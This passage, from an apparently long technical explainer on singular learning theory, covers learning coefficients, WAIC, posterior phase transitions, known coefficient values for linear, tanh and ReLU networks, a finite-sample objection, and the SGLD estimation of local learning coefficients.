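| a²b⁴ | 1.7 | 0.00025 |

With 1,000 examples, the Bayesian prediction for the a²b⁴ loss has a quarter of the excess loss of a regular model with the same number of parameters. The table wrongly shows a smaller penalty for (ab)² than for a²b⁴ because it leaves out the constant terms. Using the exact volumes, −log V(1/1,000) is 2.0 for (ab)² and 1.1 for a²b⁴. Without the constants, the order is correct only above about 5,500 examples.

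*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) reports simulations in which the average excess loss was 3% to 5% above λ/n for the four models with known λ. This confirms the law, but the models were small, so it does not show that λ is small in a large network.

### Resolving the singularities

The hand calculations were easy because (ab)² and a²b⁴ are products of powers, so the integrals separate. Most losses are not. The proof relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, by which a change of coordinates can turn any analytic loss into such a product. (A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it near every point.) In the new coordinates u, which may require several overlapping patches,

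K = u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d),

and the prior, multiplied by the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, is a positive function times |u₁^h₁ × … × u_d^h_d|.

The loss a² + b² shows how this works. Substituting a = u and b = uv turns the sum into the product u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponents. For u, k = 1 because the loss contains u², and h = 1 because the substitution multiplies area by |u|. For v, k = 0. The substitution replaces the origin with a line of directions, one for each value of v. A second patch, with a and b exchanged, covers the directions close to the b axis. More complicated losses need several such substitutions in a row.

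In these coordinates the zeta function splits into one-dimensional integrals of u^(2kz + h), each of which equals 1/(2kz + h + 1) and becomes infinite at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that share this value. For a² + b² the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. All resolutions of a given loss give the same λ and m.

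So far K has been the expected loss, but learning depends on the training loss, which contains noise. Watanabe writes the training loss of w, measured from that of w*, as

Kₙ(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξₙ(w),

where ξₙ(w) is the sampling noise scaled to have roughly constant size. At the best settings, ξₙ is zero divided by zero. In a linear regression on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose true coefficients are both zero, each example contributes noise proportional to (ax₁ + bx₂)/√(a² + b²), which has no definite value at the origin. After the substitution it becomes (x₁ + vx₂)/√(1 + v²), apart from a sign, and that has a definite value for every direction v. Resolution has the same effect in general. As n grows, ξₙ then converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal.

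The last step is to set t = nK, which measures loss in units of 1/n. The likelihood factor becomes exp(−t + √t ξ), which no longer contains n, and the prior contributes n^(−λ) (ln n)^(m−1) t^(λ−1) dt. Taking minus the logarithm of the integral gives the free-energy formula, in which noise affects only the term that does not grow with n. Without noise, t would follow a gamma distribution with mean λ, so a setting drawn from the posterior would have an average excess loss of λ/n. Noise raises this average, but averaging the predictions of many settings lowers the loss by the same amount in expectation.

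### Averaged and single-draw predictions

That amount defines a second quantity, the singular fluctuation ν. For each training example, the log of the probability that a setting gives it has a variance across the posterior. The expected sum of these variances over the n examples approaches 2ν. In the coin model the sum approaches 1, so ν = 1/2.

Watanabe derives four errors from λ and ν. A learner can average its predictions over the posterior or use a single setting drawn from it, and one can measure the loss of either method on new data or on the training data. The expected losses relative to that of w*, to order 1/n, are as follows.

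| Prediction | New data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the posterior | λ/n | (λ − 2ν)/n |
| Single draw | (λ + ν)/n | (λ − ν)/n |

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ = ν = d/2. The averaged prediction's loss is then d/2n above the optimum on new data and d/2n below it on the training data, as with maximum likelihood. A single draw's loss is d/n above the optimum on new data and, on average, equal to it on the training data. In both cases the gap between new and training data is d/n, which is Akaike's correction.

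In a singular model, λ and ν generally differ. The excess loss of the averaged prediction depends only on λ, whereas the generalisation gap is 2ν/n for either kind of prediction, so a small λ does not imply a small gap. *Dead Directions* (2026) also stresses that the excess loss and the gap depend on different coefficients.

λ and ν can also differ in a regular model that is wrong. In the earlier model, which assumes a variance of 1 when the real variance is 4, λ is still 1/2, but ν is half of Takeuchi's trace, or 2. The gap is 4/n, which matches Takeuchi's correction. Maximum likelihood has an expected loss 2/n above that of the best setting. The averaged prediction's expected loss is only 0.5/n above it, because averaging widens the predicted distribution, which partly makes up for the variance being set too low.

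One can compute 2ν/n, an average of variances, from posterior samples without knowing λ or the true distribution. Adding it to the training loss gives Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates the loss on new data for both regular and singular models. WAIC is right on average, but it makes a model look better than usual when the training set happens to produce a worse one than usual. This is because, to order 1/n, the excess loss and WAIC's deviation from the training loss of w* always add up to 2λ/n.

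The geometric meaning of ν is less clear than that of λ, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes it as still unknown. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets ν by analogy with physics, as the curvature of the free energy with respect to the weight given to the data.

### How the posterior jumps between solutions

A network may have several separate groups of good settings, each with its own loss and its own local learning coefficient. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, divides the parameter set into regions and shows that, up to smaller terms, the free energy is the smallest value of

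n L(w_k) + λ_k ln n,

where w_k is the best setting in region k and λ_k its learning coefficient. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−its free energy), so nearly all of it goes to the region with the lowest value. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only like ln n. With few examples, the posterior therefore favours solutions with a low λ, and with more examples it accepts a higher λ in exchange for a better fit.

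Suppose solution A has λ = 5 and solution B has λ = 20, but B's best loss is the lowest possible, 0.02 nats below A's. Omitting shared terms, the free energy is 0.02n + 5 ln n for A and 20 ln n for B. A posterior confined to A would have an excess loss of 0.02 + 5/n, and one confined to B would have an excess loss of 20/n.

| n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B |
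|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 41 | 124 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 138 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 246 | 184 | 0.0205 | 0.002 |

The free energies cross at about 6,600 examples. Apart from sampling noise, the odds change from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B within about 520 examples, so the posterior jumps from A to B. In a regular model, the posterior would narrow around one setting.

The posterior also jumps to B late. B predicts better from 750 examples onwards, but the posterior stays concentrated on A until there are nearly nine times as many. Watanabe makes the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest excess loss. Schwarz's criterion and Akaike's conflict in a similar way.

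It is less certain that such jumps occur in practice. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives Filan two reasons for caution. First, the formula leaves out smaller terms that could hide a jump at realistic sample sizes. Second, it describes how a posterior changes as the data set grows, but the stages that researchers look for in networks occur during gradient descent, and no theorem connects the two processes.

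### What the theorems assume

The proofs require several conditions besides independent examples, and large networks strain most of them.

The loss must be an analytic function of the weights, since Hironaka's theorem applies only to such functions. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh generally qualify, but ReLU networks do not. Murfet and colleagues give a counterexample with one weight, b, in which the true function is ReLU(x), the model is ReLU(x − b) and x is uniform between −N and N. The excess loss is proportional to Nb² − ⅔b³ when b is positive and to Nb² − ⅓b³ when b is negative, so its third derivative jumps at b = 0. The problem is probably minor, since their estimates of λ for a network with 21 weights changed by less than 1% when they replaced ReLU with a very similar analytic activation.

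The set of allowed weights must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary. Otherwise the loss may approach its minimum only as some weight goes to infinity, and the volume near the best settings may follow a different law. Ordinary training sets no hard limit on the weights, although a penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

The theorems assume that the sample size n goes to infinity while the model stays fixed. In practice n is finite, and researchers usually enlarge a network when they get more data. The theorems do not specify how large n must be for a given network. According to Pepin Lehalleur's *Singular learning theory* (2024), Watanabe's proofs do contain bounds for every n, but nobody seems to have used them.

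The log-likelihood ratio between the best setting and any other must have *relatively finite variance*, meaning that its variance is at most a constant times its mean, K(w). This holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution. It can fail when the model is both singular and wrong, as a network trained on photographs or text presumably is. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model only allows the probability of heads to be at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The settings 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good, so K is zero at both, but their predictions differ. After 1,000 tosses, their total log losses typically differ by about 13 nats, because the numbers of heads and tails are rarely equal. The difference grows like √n, faster than λ ln n, so the free-energy formula no longer holds. A wrong model can still satisfy the condition if all its best settings give the same predictions, as the example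 with the wrong variance does.

Finally, the theorems apply only to a Bayesian learner that averages over the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. Approximations may have different coefficients. Even when every condition holds, λ is an input to the theorems, so they don't explain why a network has a small λ on real tasks.

### Maximum likelihood in the same model

In a regular model, maximum likelihood and Bayesian averaging have the same excess loss to order 1/n, but in a singular model maximum likelihood can be much worse. Watanabe uses the resolved coordinates to show that the loss of maximum likelihood is S/2n above the optimum on new data and S/2n below it on the training data, where S is the largest value of the squared noise ξ² over all the best settings.

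The regular loss a² + b² provides a check. Here S, the maximum over all directions v, is the sum of two independent squared standard normal variables. Its mean is 2, so the excess loss is 2/2n, which is d/2n with d = 2.

Suppose the model is a sin(bx) plus normal noise, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2π and b between 1 and 1,000, and the true function is zero. The best settings have a = 0 and any b, so maximum likelihood can fit the noise with whichever frequency matches it best. Sines with whole-number frequencies are uncorrelated over these inputs, so the fit is at least as好 as the largest of 1,000 independent squared normal variables, which averages about 12. When n is large, the excess loss is therefore at least about 6/n, whereas the classical rule for two parameters would give 1/n. The loss grows like a², so λ = 1/2 and the Bayesian excess loss is 0.5/n, at most about a twelfth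 of the maximum-likelihood figure.

Averaging helps because only a narrow range of frequencies fits the noise well. The best frequency may make the data about 400 times as probable as the zero function does, but the narrow range around it covers only about a thousandth of the range of b, so it doesn't dominate the posterior. If b had no upper limit, S would have none either, so some frequency would always fit the noise better and no maximum-likelihood estimate would exist. Watanabe uses this model to explain why the parameter set must be compact.

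Murfet and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in small ReLU networks with three inputs and three outputs. They trained each network by gradient descent on data from a random network of the same design, then froze the early layers and sampled the posterior over the 18 weights in the last two layers. They fitted the excess loss as a constant divided by n. In the two designs with a ReLU between the last two layers, averaging reduced the constant from 5.3 to 3.1 and from 2.0 to 0.8. In the two designs without it, averaging reduced the constant by only about 10%. Approximating the posterior by a bell curve, as the classical theory does, gave constants above 1,000 even for the last layer alone.

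These networks were small enough for the sampling to work, and even then it left the early layers at their trained values. In a large network, gradient descent may also stop far from the maximum-likelihood setting, so neither λ nor S/2 necessarily describes the result.

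## Learning coefficients of actual networks, and how much data the formula needs

The learning coefficient λ depends on the true function as well as on the network, so each known value holds only for a particular network and true function. Mathematicians have computed or bounded λ for several kinds of network, nearly always with a true function that a much smaller network could compute. Most of these values are far below d/2. They differ in how they change with a network's width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers).

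### Linear networks and low-rank adaptation

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but it is singular because many sets of matrices have the same product. With two matrices it is called reduced-rank regression, since a narrow middle layer limits the rank of the product (the number of independent directions in its output). *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives an exact formula for λ for any number of layers of any widths.

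Suppose the true function is zero and every layer, including the input and output, has m units. With L matrices and no biases, the formula reduces to

λ = m²(L + 1)/(4L),

plus a small rounding term that is zero in the cases below, where m = 100.

| Weight matrices | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2,750 |

As the network gets deeper, d/2 grows without limit while λ falls towards 2,500. In a network with two matrices, λ rises with the number of hidden units until it reaches 5,000 at 200 units, which is the number of inputs and outputs combined. Adding more hidden units doesn't change λ further.

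Aoyagi gives the fall in λ with depth as one reason deep linear networks work well, but this fall depends on the true function having a low rank. If the true matrix has the full rank of 100, λ is 5,000 at every depth. The extra layers act like a prior that favours low-rank matrices, so they help only if the true matrix has low rank.

Low-rank adaptation, the standard way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources, has the same structure. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights to learn, so d/2 is 32,768. The formula for reduced-rank regression gives λ = 16,376 if the right correction is zero and 32,736 if it has rank 8. Both values grow roughly in proportion to the width of the layer.

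Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, work out when that formula applies, treating the network's output as linear in the correction. Whether it applies depends on the activations that enter the adapted layer and on how sensitive the final output is to that layer. The formula holds if every relevant low-rank correction changes the output on the data. If some corrections have no effect, more parameter settings become indistinguishable and λ can be lower. The smallest λ may then belong to corrections of a different rank from the true one. In their experiments on simple networks and transformers, these conditions varied strongly from layer to layer, so the size of the correction alone doesn't determine λ.

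### Tanh networks

Take a network with one input, one output and H hidden units, which computes the sum of a_h tanh(b_h x), and let the true function again be zero. Since tanh is an infinite sum of odd powers, the output is

c₁(Σ a_h b_h) x + c₃(Σ a_h b_h³) x³ + c₅(Σ a_h b_h⁵) x⁵ + …

For the excess loss to be about 1/n, each sum in brackets must be at most about n^(−1/2). Either the output weights a_h make the terms of the sum cancel, or the input weights b_h are small enough that the terms don't need to cancel.

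Suppose all H input weights are at most n^(−t). The prior probability of this is about n^(−tH). The sum for the power p then has size n^(−pt), which is small enough already if pt is at least 1/2. If not, it must cancel, which multiplies the probability by a further n^(−(1/2 − pt)). The total exponent is

tH + Σ (1/2 − pt), summed over the odd powers p below 1/(2t),

and λ is at most its smallest value over t. With 128 hidden units the best choice is t = 1/46. Shrinking the input weights then contributes 2.78 and cancelling the first eleven sums contributes 2.87, for a total of 5.65.

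This upper bound is in fact the exact value. Watanabe quotes the general formula, in which k is the whole-number part of √H:

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2).

So λ grows with width, but only like √H/2, whereas d/2 is H.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extends this trade-off to other smooth activations and to more inputs and outputs, and compares it to shopping on a budget. If the true function is zero, the budget is the number of input weights, and each coefficient that must vanish uses up an amount equal to its power. One takes the coefficients in order of increasing power until the budget runs out, up to as many as there are output weights. Then 2λ is at most the number of coefficients taken, counting fractions. In the example, the budget is 128. The coefficients with powers 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 21 use 121, and the remaining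 7 covers 7/23 of the next. That makes 11.3 coefficients, or λ = 5.65. For the swish activation, whose series contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, the same budget gives 5.9.

With more inputs there are more coefficients at each power, so the bound grows faster with width. The bound can also be too high, as it is for the linear network with two 100 × 100 matrices, where the rule gives a bound of 5,000 but the exact value is 3,750.

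### ReLU networks

The usual theorems do not cover ReLU networks because they are not analytic. In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) get around this by describing one large region of good parameter settings and measuring its volume. They assume that a ReLU network with d* weights and biases generates the data, and that the learner's network has more units and layers than that one.

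Beyond the first layer, where incoming signals are never negative, a redundant unit outputs zero if its bias and incoming weights are all negative, however negative they are. An extra layer acts as a linear map as long as its useful units stay in their positive range, and the last layer can compensate for that map. Only d* parameters have to be accurate to within about 1/√n, so λ is at most d*/2. The learner's depth does not affect this bound, and neither does its width if the inputs are bounded or never negative. Otherwise, each extra unit in the first hidden layer adds half the width of the true network's next layer to the bound, because no fixed bias can keep a unit switched off for every possible input.

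For every n, the theorem limits the total excess loss over n examples to (d*/2) ln n + C, where the constant C depends on the size of the learner. The proof requires many redundant weights to have particular signs, and under a symmetric prior each such requirement halves the volume and adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats to C. Suppose the true network has 1,000 parameters and the proof fixes the signs of a million redundant weights. After 50,000 examples the first term is 5,400 nats, but C is at least 690,000 nats, or about 14 nats per example. The real loss may be much lower, but the bound is not useful until n is well above a million.

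For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi groups the hidden units by the inputs on which they are active. Each group behaves like a linear network, and λ is the sum of the groups' values. Each group's contribution to λ therefore stops growing once the group has enough units.

### An exact algorithm for two weights

All these results needed a separate proof for each kind of network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives a general algorithm for models with two weights, which works whenever a polynomial can replace the loss.

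The algorithm plots each term aⁱbʲ of the polynomial as the point (i, j), adds everything above and to the right of these points, and fills in any dents to make a convex region. If the diagonal i = j enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For (ab)² it enters at (2, 2) and for a²b⁴ at (4, 4), which gives the values 1/2 and 1/4 found earlier. This rule fails for a loss such as (a + b)², where the diagonal enters at (1, 1) and the rule gives 1 instead of the correct 1/2, because the loss depends only on a + b. The algorithm detects such cases and changes coordinates. Earlier methods could keep changing coordinates forever, but the new one has a proven limit on the number of steps.

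Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied it to small networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and square each unit's output between layers. Two parameters determine the matrix, so d/2 is 1 at any depth. With zero as the true function, λ near the origin was 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two, 3/28 for three, 1/20 for four and 3/124 for five. Depth lowers λ here because repeated multiplication and squaring turn small weights into a far smaller output, so more parameter settings give an output close to zero. Depth would not lower λ in the same way for a function that needs large weights.

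### A wide network that learns zero

In the July 2026 paper that contains the tanh formula, Watanabe uses λ to ask whether training more weights must increase the error. He compares two Bayesian learners on a network with M inputs, H tanh units and N outputs. One draws the input weights at random from the prior, fixes them, and trains only the output weights, which corresponds to the kernel regime. The other trains both layers. Both average over their posteriors.

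Watanabe divides the excess loss into three parts, which come from the limits of what the network can represent, from estimating the units that the task needs, and from estimating the units it doesn't need. If the true function is zero, only the third part remains. When n is much larger than H, and H much larger than M and N, the excess loss with only the output layer trained is

HN/(2n),

as in any regular model with HN parameters. With both layers trained, it is at most

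α H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)) / n,

where α depends only on M and is between 0.7 and 1.7. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe gives 500,000/n for the first learner and at most about 13,737/n for the second. The second learner has two million weights, so the classical rule would give 1,000,000/n.

However, 13,737 is too low to be a reliable bound for this network. Its formula holds in the limit of ever more hidden units with a fixed number of inputs, and 10,000 units are far too few for that limit when there are 100 inputs. Watanabe derives the formula from an older bound, which we can evaluate directly using the same trade-off as for one input. Each output has 100 linear coefficients and 171,700 cubic ones. We get the smallest exponent by shrinking all one million input weights to n^(−1/6), which makes the cubic and higher-order terms negligible. This contributes 166,667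 to the exponent, and cancelling the 10,000 linear coefficients adds 3,333. The bound is therefore 170,000/n, and Kurumadani's rule gives the same number. The true λ may be smaller, but neither result proves it.

Even 170,000 is about a third of the value for training the output layer alone and a sixth of d/2, so training a million additional weights still reduces the error, at least in the limit of large n. But 170,000/n is a small loss only when n is in the millions, and the theorem does not establish how quickly the neglected terms vanish. The task is also as easy as possible, since the best predictor ignores its input.

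One of Watanabe's inequalities needs none of these conditions. For any source of data and any sample size, training both layers gives an average free energy no higher than keeping one layer's weights random and fixed. This holds because minus the logarithm of an average is never more than the average of minus the logarithms. Since the free energy is the total log loss from predicting each example in turn, training both layers cannot increase the expected total. It could still increase the expected loss on the next example at some particular n, unless the difference between the free energies never shrinks as n grows.

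### The objection from finite samples

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that λ determines the error only at sample sizes that nobody will ever reach. Vaintrob questions what determines the volume of good settings at a realistic tolerance, but does not dispute the theorems or the idea that this volume controls Bayesian learning. Near a singularity, the volume eventually scales as the tolerance to the power λ, but the tolerance may have to be extremely small first.

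Vaintrob's example is the one-input tanh network with 128 hidden units, where the true function is zero and the inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network's output is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, one for each degree, and each term is called a mode. Under the normal distribution, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero, so the expected squared output is the sum of the squared coefficients.

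In a random network with input weights between −1 and 1, the squares of these coefficients fall roughly like exp(−π√k), where k is the degree. Even degrees are absent because tanh is odd. The rate follows from the fact that tanh, extended to complex numbers, becomes infinite at a distance of π/2 from the real line.

A mode whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n makes almost no difference to the loss on n examples. Only degrees up to about (ln n/π)² matter, and half of those are odd. Each mode that matters can add at most 1/2 to λ̂, the learning coefficient one would measure at that sample size. So λ̂ is at most about

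(ln n)²/(4π²),

which is 1.2 for a thousand examples, 4.8 for a million and 10.9 for a billion. Vaintrob conjectured that λ̂ not only stays below a multiple of (ln n)² but grows in proportion to it until it reaches λ. The free energy would then grow like (ln n)³ instead of ln n.

To test this, Vaintrob computed the expected loss almost exactly by numerical integration, sampled weights at a range of values of n, and estimated λ̂ at each. The estimates agreed with quadratic growth. Vaintrob cautions that they could be wrong, because such sampling is notoriously delicate. Vaintrob also has no proof that the actual rate equals the upper limit.

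The post took λ to be 64 for this network. Setting all 128 output weights to zero produces the zero function, so λ is at most 128/2 = 64. Vaintrob believed that the other solutions did not lower it. For λ̂ to reach 64, at least 128 odd modes must matter, up to degree 255. At the decay rate above, this takes about 6 × 10²¹ examples, over 100 million times the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on.

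### The correction, and what survives it

The value of 64 is wrong; the exact formula gives 5.65. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out the error in the comments, and Vaintrob agreed.

With that value, λ̂ needs only about 12 odd modes to reach λ, the last of degree 23, and these modes all matter once there are about 3.5 million examples. Many data sets are larger than that, so the original argument fails for this network: counting modes no longer rules out the λ/n formula at practical sample sizes.

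It regains force as networks get wider, but much more slowly than the post claimed. Here is the smallest sample size at which enough modes matter, assuming the same decay rate.

| Hidden units | Exact λ | Smallest n if λ were H/2 | Smallest n with the exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.65 | 6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 million |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 10⁶¹ | 70 billion |
| 10,000 | 50 | 10¹⁹³ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The logarithm of the threshold grows like the fourth root of the width, not the square root. With 10,000 hidden units, the threshold is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than the amount of data used in the largest training runs described earlier. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors, and larger input weights would make the coefficients decay more slowly.

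The thresholds are also only minimum requirements. The low value of 5.65 comes from settings whose input weights have shrunk to about n^(−1/46), which is about 0.5 at 45 trillion examples and reaches 0.1 only at 10⁴⁶. The derivation of λ compares powers of n and ignores constant factors, but those constants still matter when the weights have shrunk only by a factor of two. So even with 128 hidden units, λ/n is not guaranteed to be accurate at a few million examples.

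The number 64 is HN/2, the learning coefficient of the same network with fixed input weights, and Vaintrob's original threshold is about right for that network. Watanabe's proof shows why. Before the last approximation, the excess loss is half the sum of ν/(nν + 1), where the values ν measure how much the hidden units' outputs vary in different directions. This equals γ/(2n), where γ is the effective number of parameters from classical regression. The excess loss gets close to H/(2n) only when every nν is much larger than 1, and for smooth units such as tanh most of the ν are tiny. The figure of 500,000/n above may therefore also be accurate only for an enormous sample.

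Gerraty also objected to the claim that the threshold must grow with width. In a linear network, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, even if a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities, follows the last layer. λ can also stop growing in a ReLU network. Vaintrob accepted the objection for linear networks and for activations with few terms in their power series. The claim is therefore strongest for wide networks with smooth activations such as tanh.

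Vaintrob expects the gap to be even larger in realistic networks, because high-dimensional inputs and depth weaken exact singularities, but gives no calculation for them. In the example, λ̂ is below λ when the sample is small, so the excess loss should be smaller than λ/n. The objection therefore doesn't imply that networks learn worse than the theory predicts. If λ̂ is often far from λ, a measured λ̂ can still describe how many directions the data constrain, but we can learn little about the singularity from it.

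### When no setting of the weights is right

Nearly all these values depend on the assumption that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. For instance, *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that the theorem on deep linear networks takes the true function to be linear, with a rank that the network can represent. Photographs and text presumably don't meet such conditions. The theorems also don't cover examples that depend on one another, such as the words of a text, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending them to such examples as an open problem.

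Aoyagi defines λ around the settings with the lowest loss, whether or not they match the truth, provided that the condition of relatively finite variance holds. The known values for linear networks with squared loss then remain valid if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The errors of the best linear fit are uncorrelated with the inputs, so the extra loss of any other matrix depends only on its difference from the best one, as before. But the best matrix for real data almost always has full rank. In the example with 100 units per layer, λ is then 5,000 at every depth, and the advantage of deeper networks disappears.

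The same could happen in nonlinear networks. If no setting is exactly right, each additional unit can usually improve the fit a little, so no unit is redundant at the best setting. λ may then not include the savings calculated for the zero function. Those savings can still matter at realistic sample sizes, because a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss has the lower free energy until n is large.

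Nagayasu and Watanabe show that their bound still holds if a small ReLU network approximates the truth with a divergence that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. If the network is fixed and cannot represent the truth exactly, the divergence is a fixed positive number, so the condition eventually fails as n grows. The condition can hold if the approximating network grows with the sample, but then d*/2 grows too.

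Their proof also contains an inequality that requires no setting to be right, no particular activation and no minimum sample size, although it still assumes independent examples. Let V(ε) now be the prior probability of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest that any predictor could reach. The inequality implies that the average excess loss over the first n examples is at most

ε + ln(1/V(ε))/n

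for every ε. This replaces the limiting exponent λ with the volume at a tolerance one can choose. If one random setting in e^5,000 came within 0.1 nats of the best possible loss, a Bayesian learner's average excess loss over 50,000 examples would be at most 0.2 nats, whatever the value of λ.

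## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

No formula gives λ for a network trained on photographs or text. Drawing random weights and counting the good ones won't work either, because if only one setting in e^5,000 is good, random draws will almost never find one. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) start from trained weights and measure how much the loss rises around them. Their estimate, λ̂, is meant to approximate the local learning coefficient, which depends only on the parameters near one solution.

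### Sampling around a solution

Let ŵ be the trained weights. The method draws other settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½α‖w − ŵ‖²).

The first term gives more weight to settings with a low training loss. The inverse temperature β is less than one, which weakens this effect, so the samples spread further than those of an ordinary posterior. The second term, a quadratic penalty of strength α, keeps the samples near ŵ.

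Nobody can draw such samples exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from ŵ, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples, multiplies it by nβ, adds the pull of the penalty and moves the weights downhill by η/2 times the total, where η is the step size. It then adds an independent normal number with variance η to every weight. The loss rises at first, as the noise pushes the weights away from ŵ, and levels off when noise and gradient balance. The method discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest and computes

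λ̂ = nβ × [average Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(ŵ)].

A quadratic loss shows why this works. If the penalty is negligible, the samples have variance 1/(nβh) in a direction with curvature h. This raises the average loss by ½h × 1/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives a contribution of ½ to λ̂. A regular model has d such directions, so λ̂ = d/2. In a singular model, the volume law implies that nβ times the excess loss has a gamma distribution with mean λ, so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ) and λ̂ recovers λ.

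### Where the temperature comes from

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln n, following Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), a way to compute the free energy from a single sampling run. Define

F(β) = −ln ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

so that F(0) = 0 and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is the average of nLₙ over samples drawn at that β. The free energy is therefore the mean of these averages over all β from 0 to 1, and it must equal the average at some particular β in between. Since the average at β is about nLₙ(w*) + λ/β, and the free energy is about nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n, the two agree at β = 1/ln n. Subtracting nLₙ(ŵ) and dividing by ln n turns the criterion into λ̂.

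The match holds only to leading order. Sampling noise in the data shifts λ̂ by roughly √(λ/(2 ln n)), which is about 7 for λ = 1,000 and n = 50,000. Multiplicity can matter more. For the two-weight loss (ab)², which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, exact sampling of the expected loss without a penalty gives

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(ln(nβ) + 1.96).

This is 0.36 at a thousand examples and still only 0.42 at a million.

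The penalty also leaves a gap in the proof. Lau and colleagues show that their local criterion and the free energy with the penalty have the same leading coefficient, but they only conjecture that a suitable α makes this coefficient equal to the local λ. As n grows with α fixed, the penalty becomes negligible relative to the loss, so a sampling chain run indefinitely could move to a different solution.

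### Penalty, temperature and step size

With the penalty included, a direction of curvature h in a bowl contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + α).

This is half of MacKay's fraction s/(s + α), with s = nβh. For a quadratic loss, λ̂ is therefore half the effective degrees of freedom. A shallow direction with nβh far below α adds almost nothing to λ̂, even though it would add ½ to the true λ, so a strong penalty lowers λ̂. A weak penalty lets the samples move far from ŵ, sometimes to points with a lower loss, which can make λ̂ negative.

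If the volume law held exactly, every temperature would give the same estimate. In practice, β affects which directions contribute. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates at β = 1/ln n on language models, so they fixed nβ at 30 and α at 300. At those settings, a direction makes half of its full contribution at a curvature of 10.

The step size matters because the sampler needs about 2/(η(nβh + α)) steps before its samples stop depending on the starting point. If the steps are too small for the length of the chain, the samples don't spread fully along the shallower directions and λ̂ comes out too low. If they are too large, the chain becomes unstable and λ̂ comes out too high, or the numbers overflow. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping the acceptance probability, which comes from a related sampling method and drops when steps are too large, between 0.9 and 0.95. They also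 lengthen the chain until the loss is flat, because λ̂ can be seriously underestimated even when the loss is rising only slowly.

### Calibration on networks with known λ

Deep linear networks offer the best check, since Aoyagi's formula gives their λ. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with roughly a thousand to a hundred million weights and up to 40 hidden layers. They lowered the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the networks more singular, and produced 100,000 or a million training examples from each network. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by gradient descent.

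Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, repeated the check on linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The exact learning coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so both terms were too small, by about 13% and 14% respectively.

Lakkapragada also measured λ̂ for polynomials of degree up to 1,000, fitted to 500 points. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but λ̂ was lower, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval have identical coefficients, so the cause can't be that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials coincide, as Lakkapragada suggests. A more likely cause is shallow curvature in the loss. High powers of numbers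 below one are tiny, so changing their coefficients hardly changes the loss, and the penalty and the limited chain length suppress those coefficients' contribution to λ̂.

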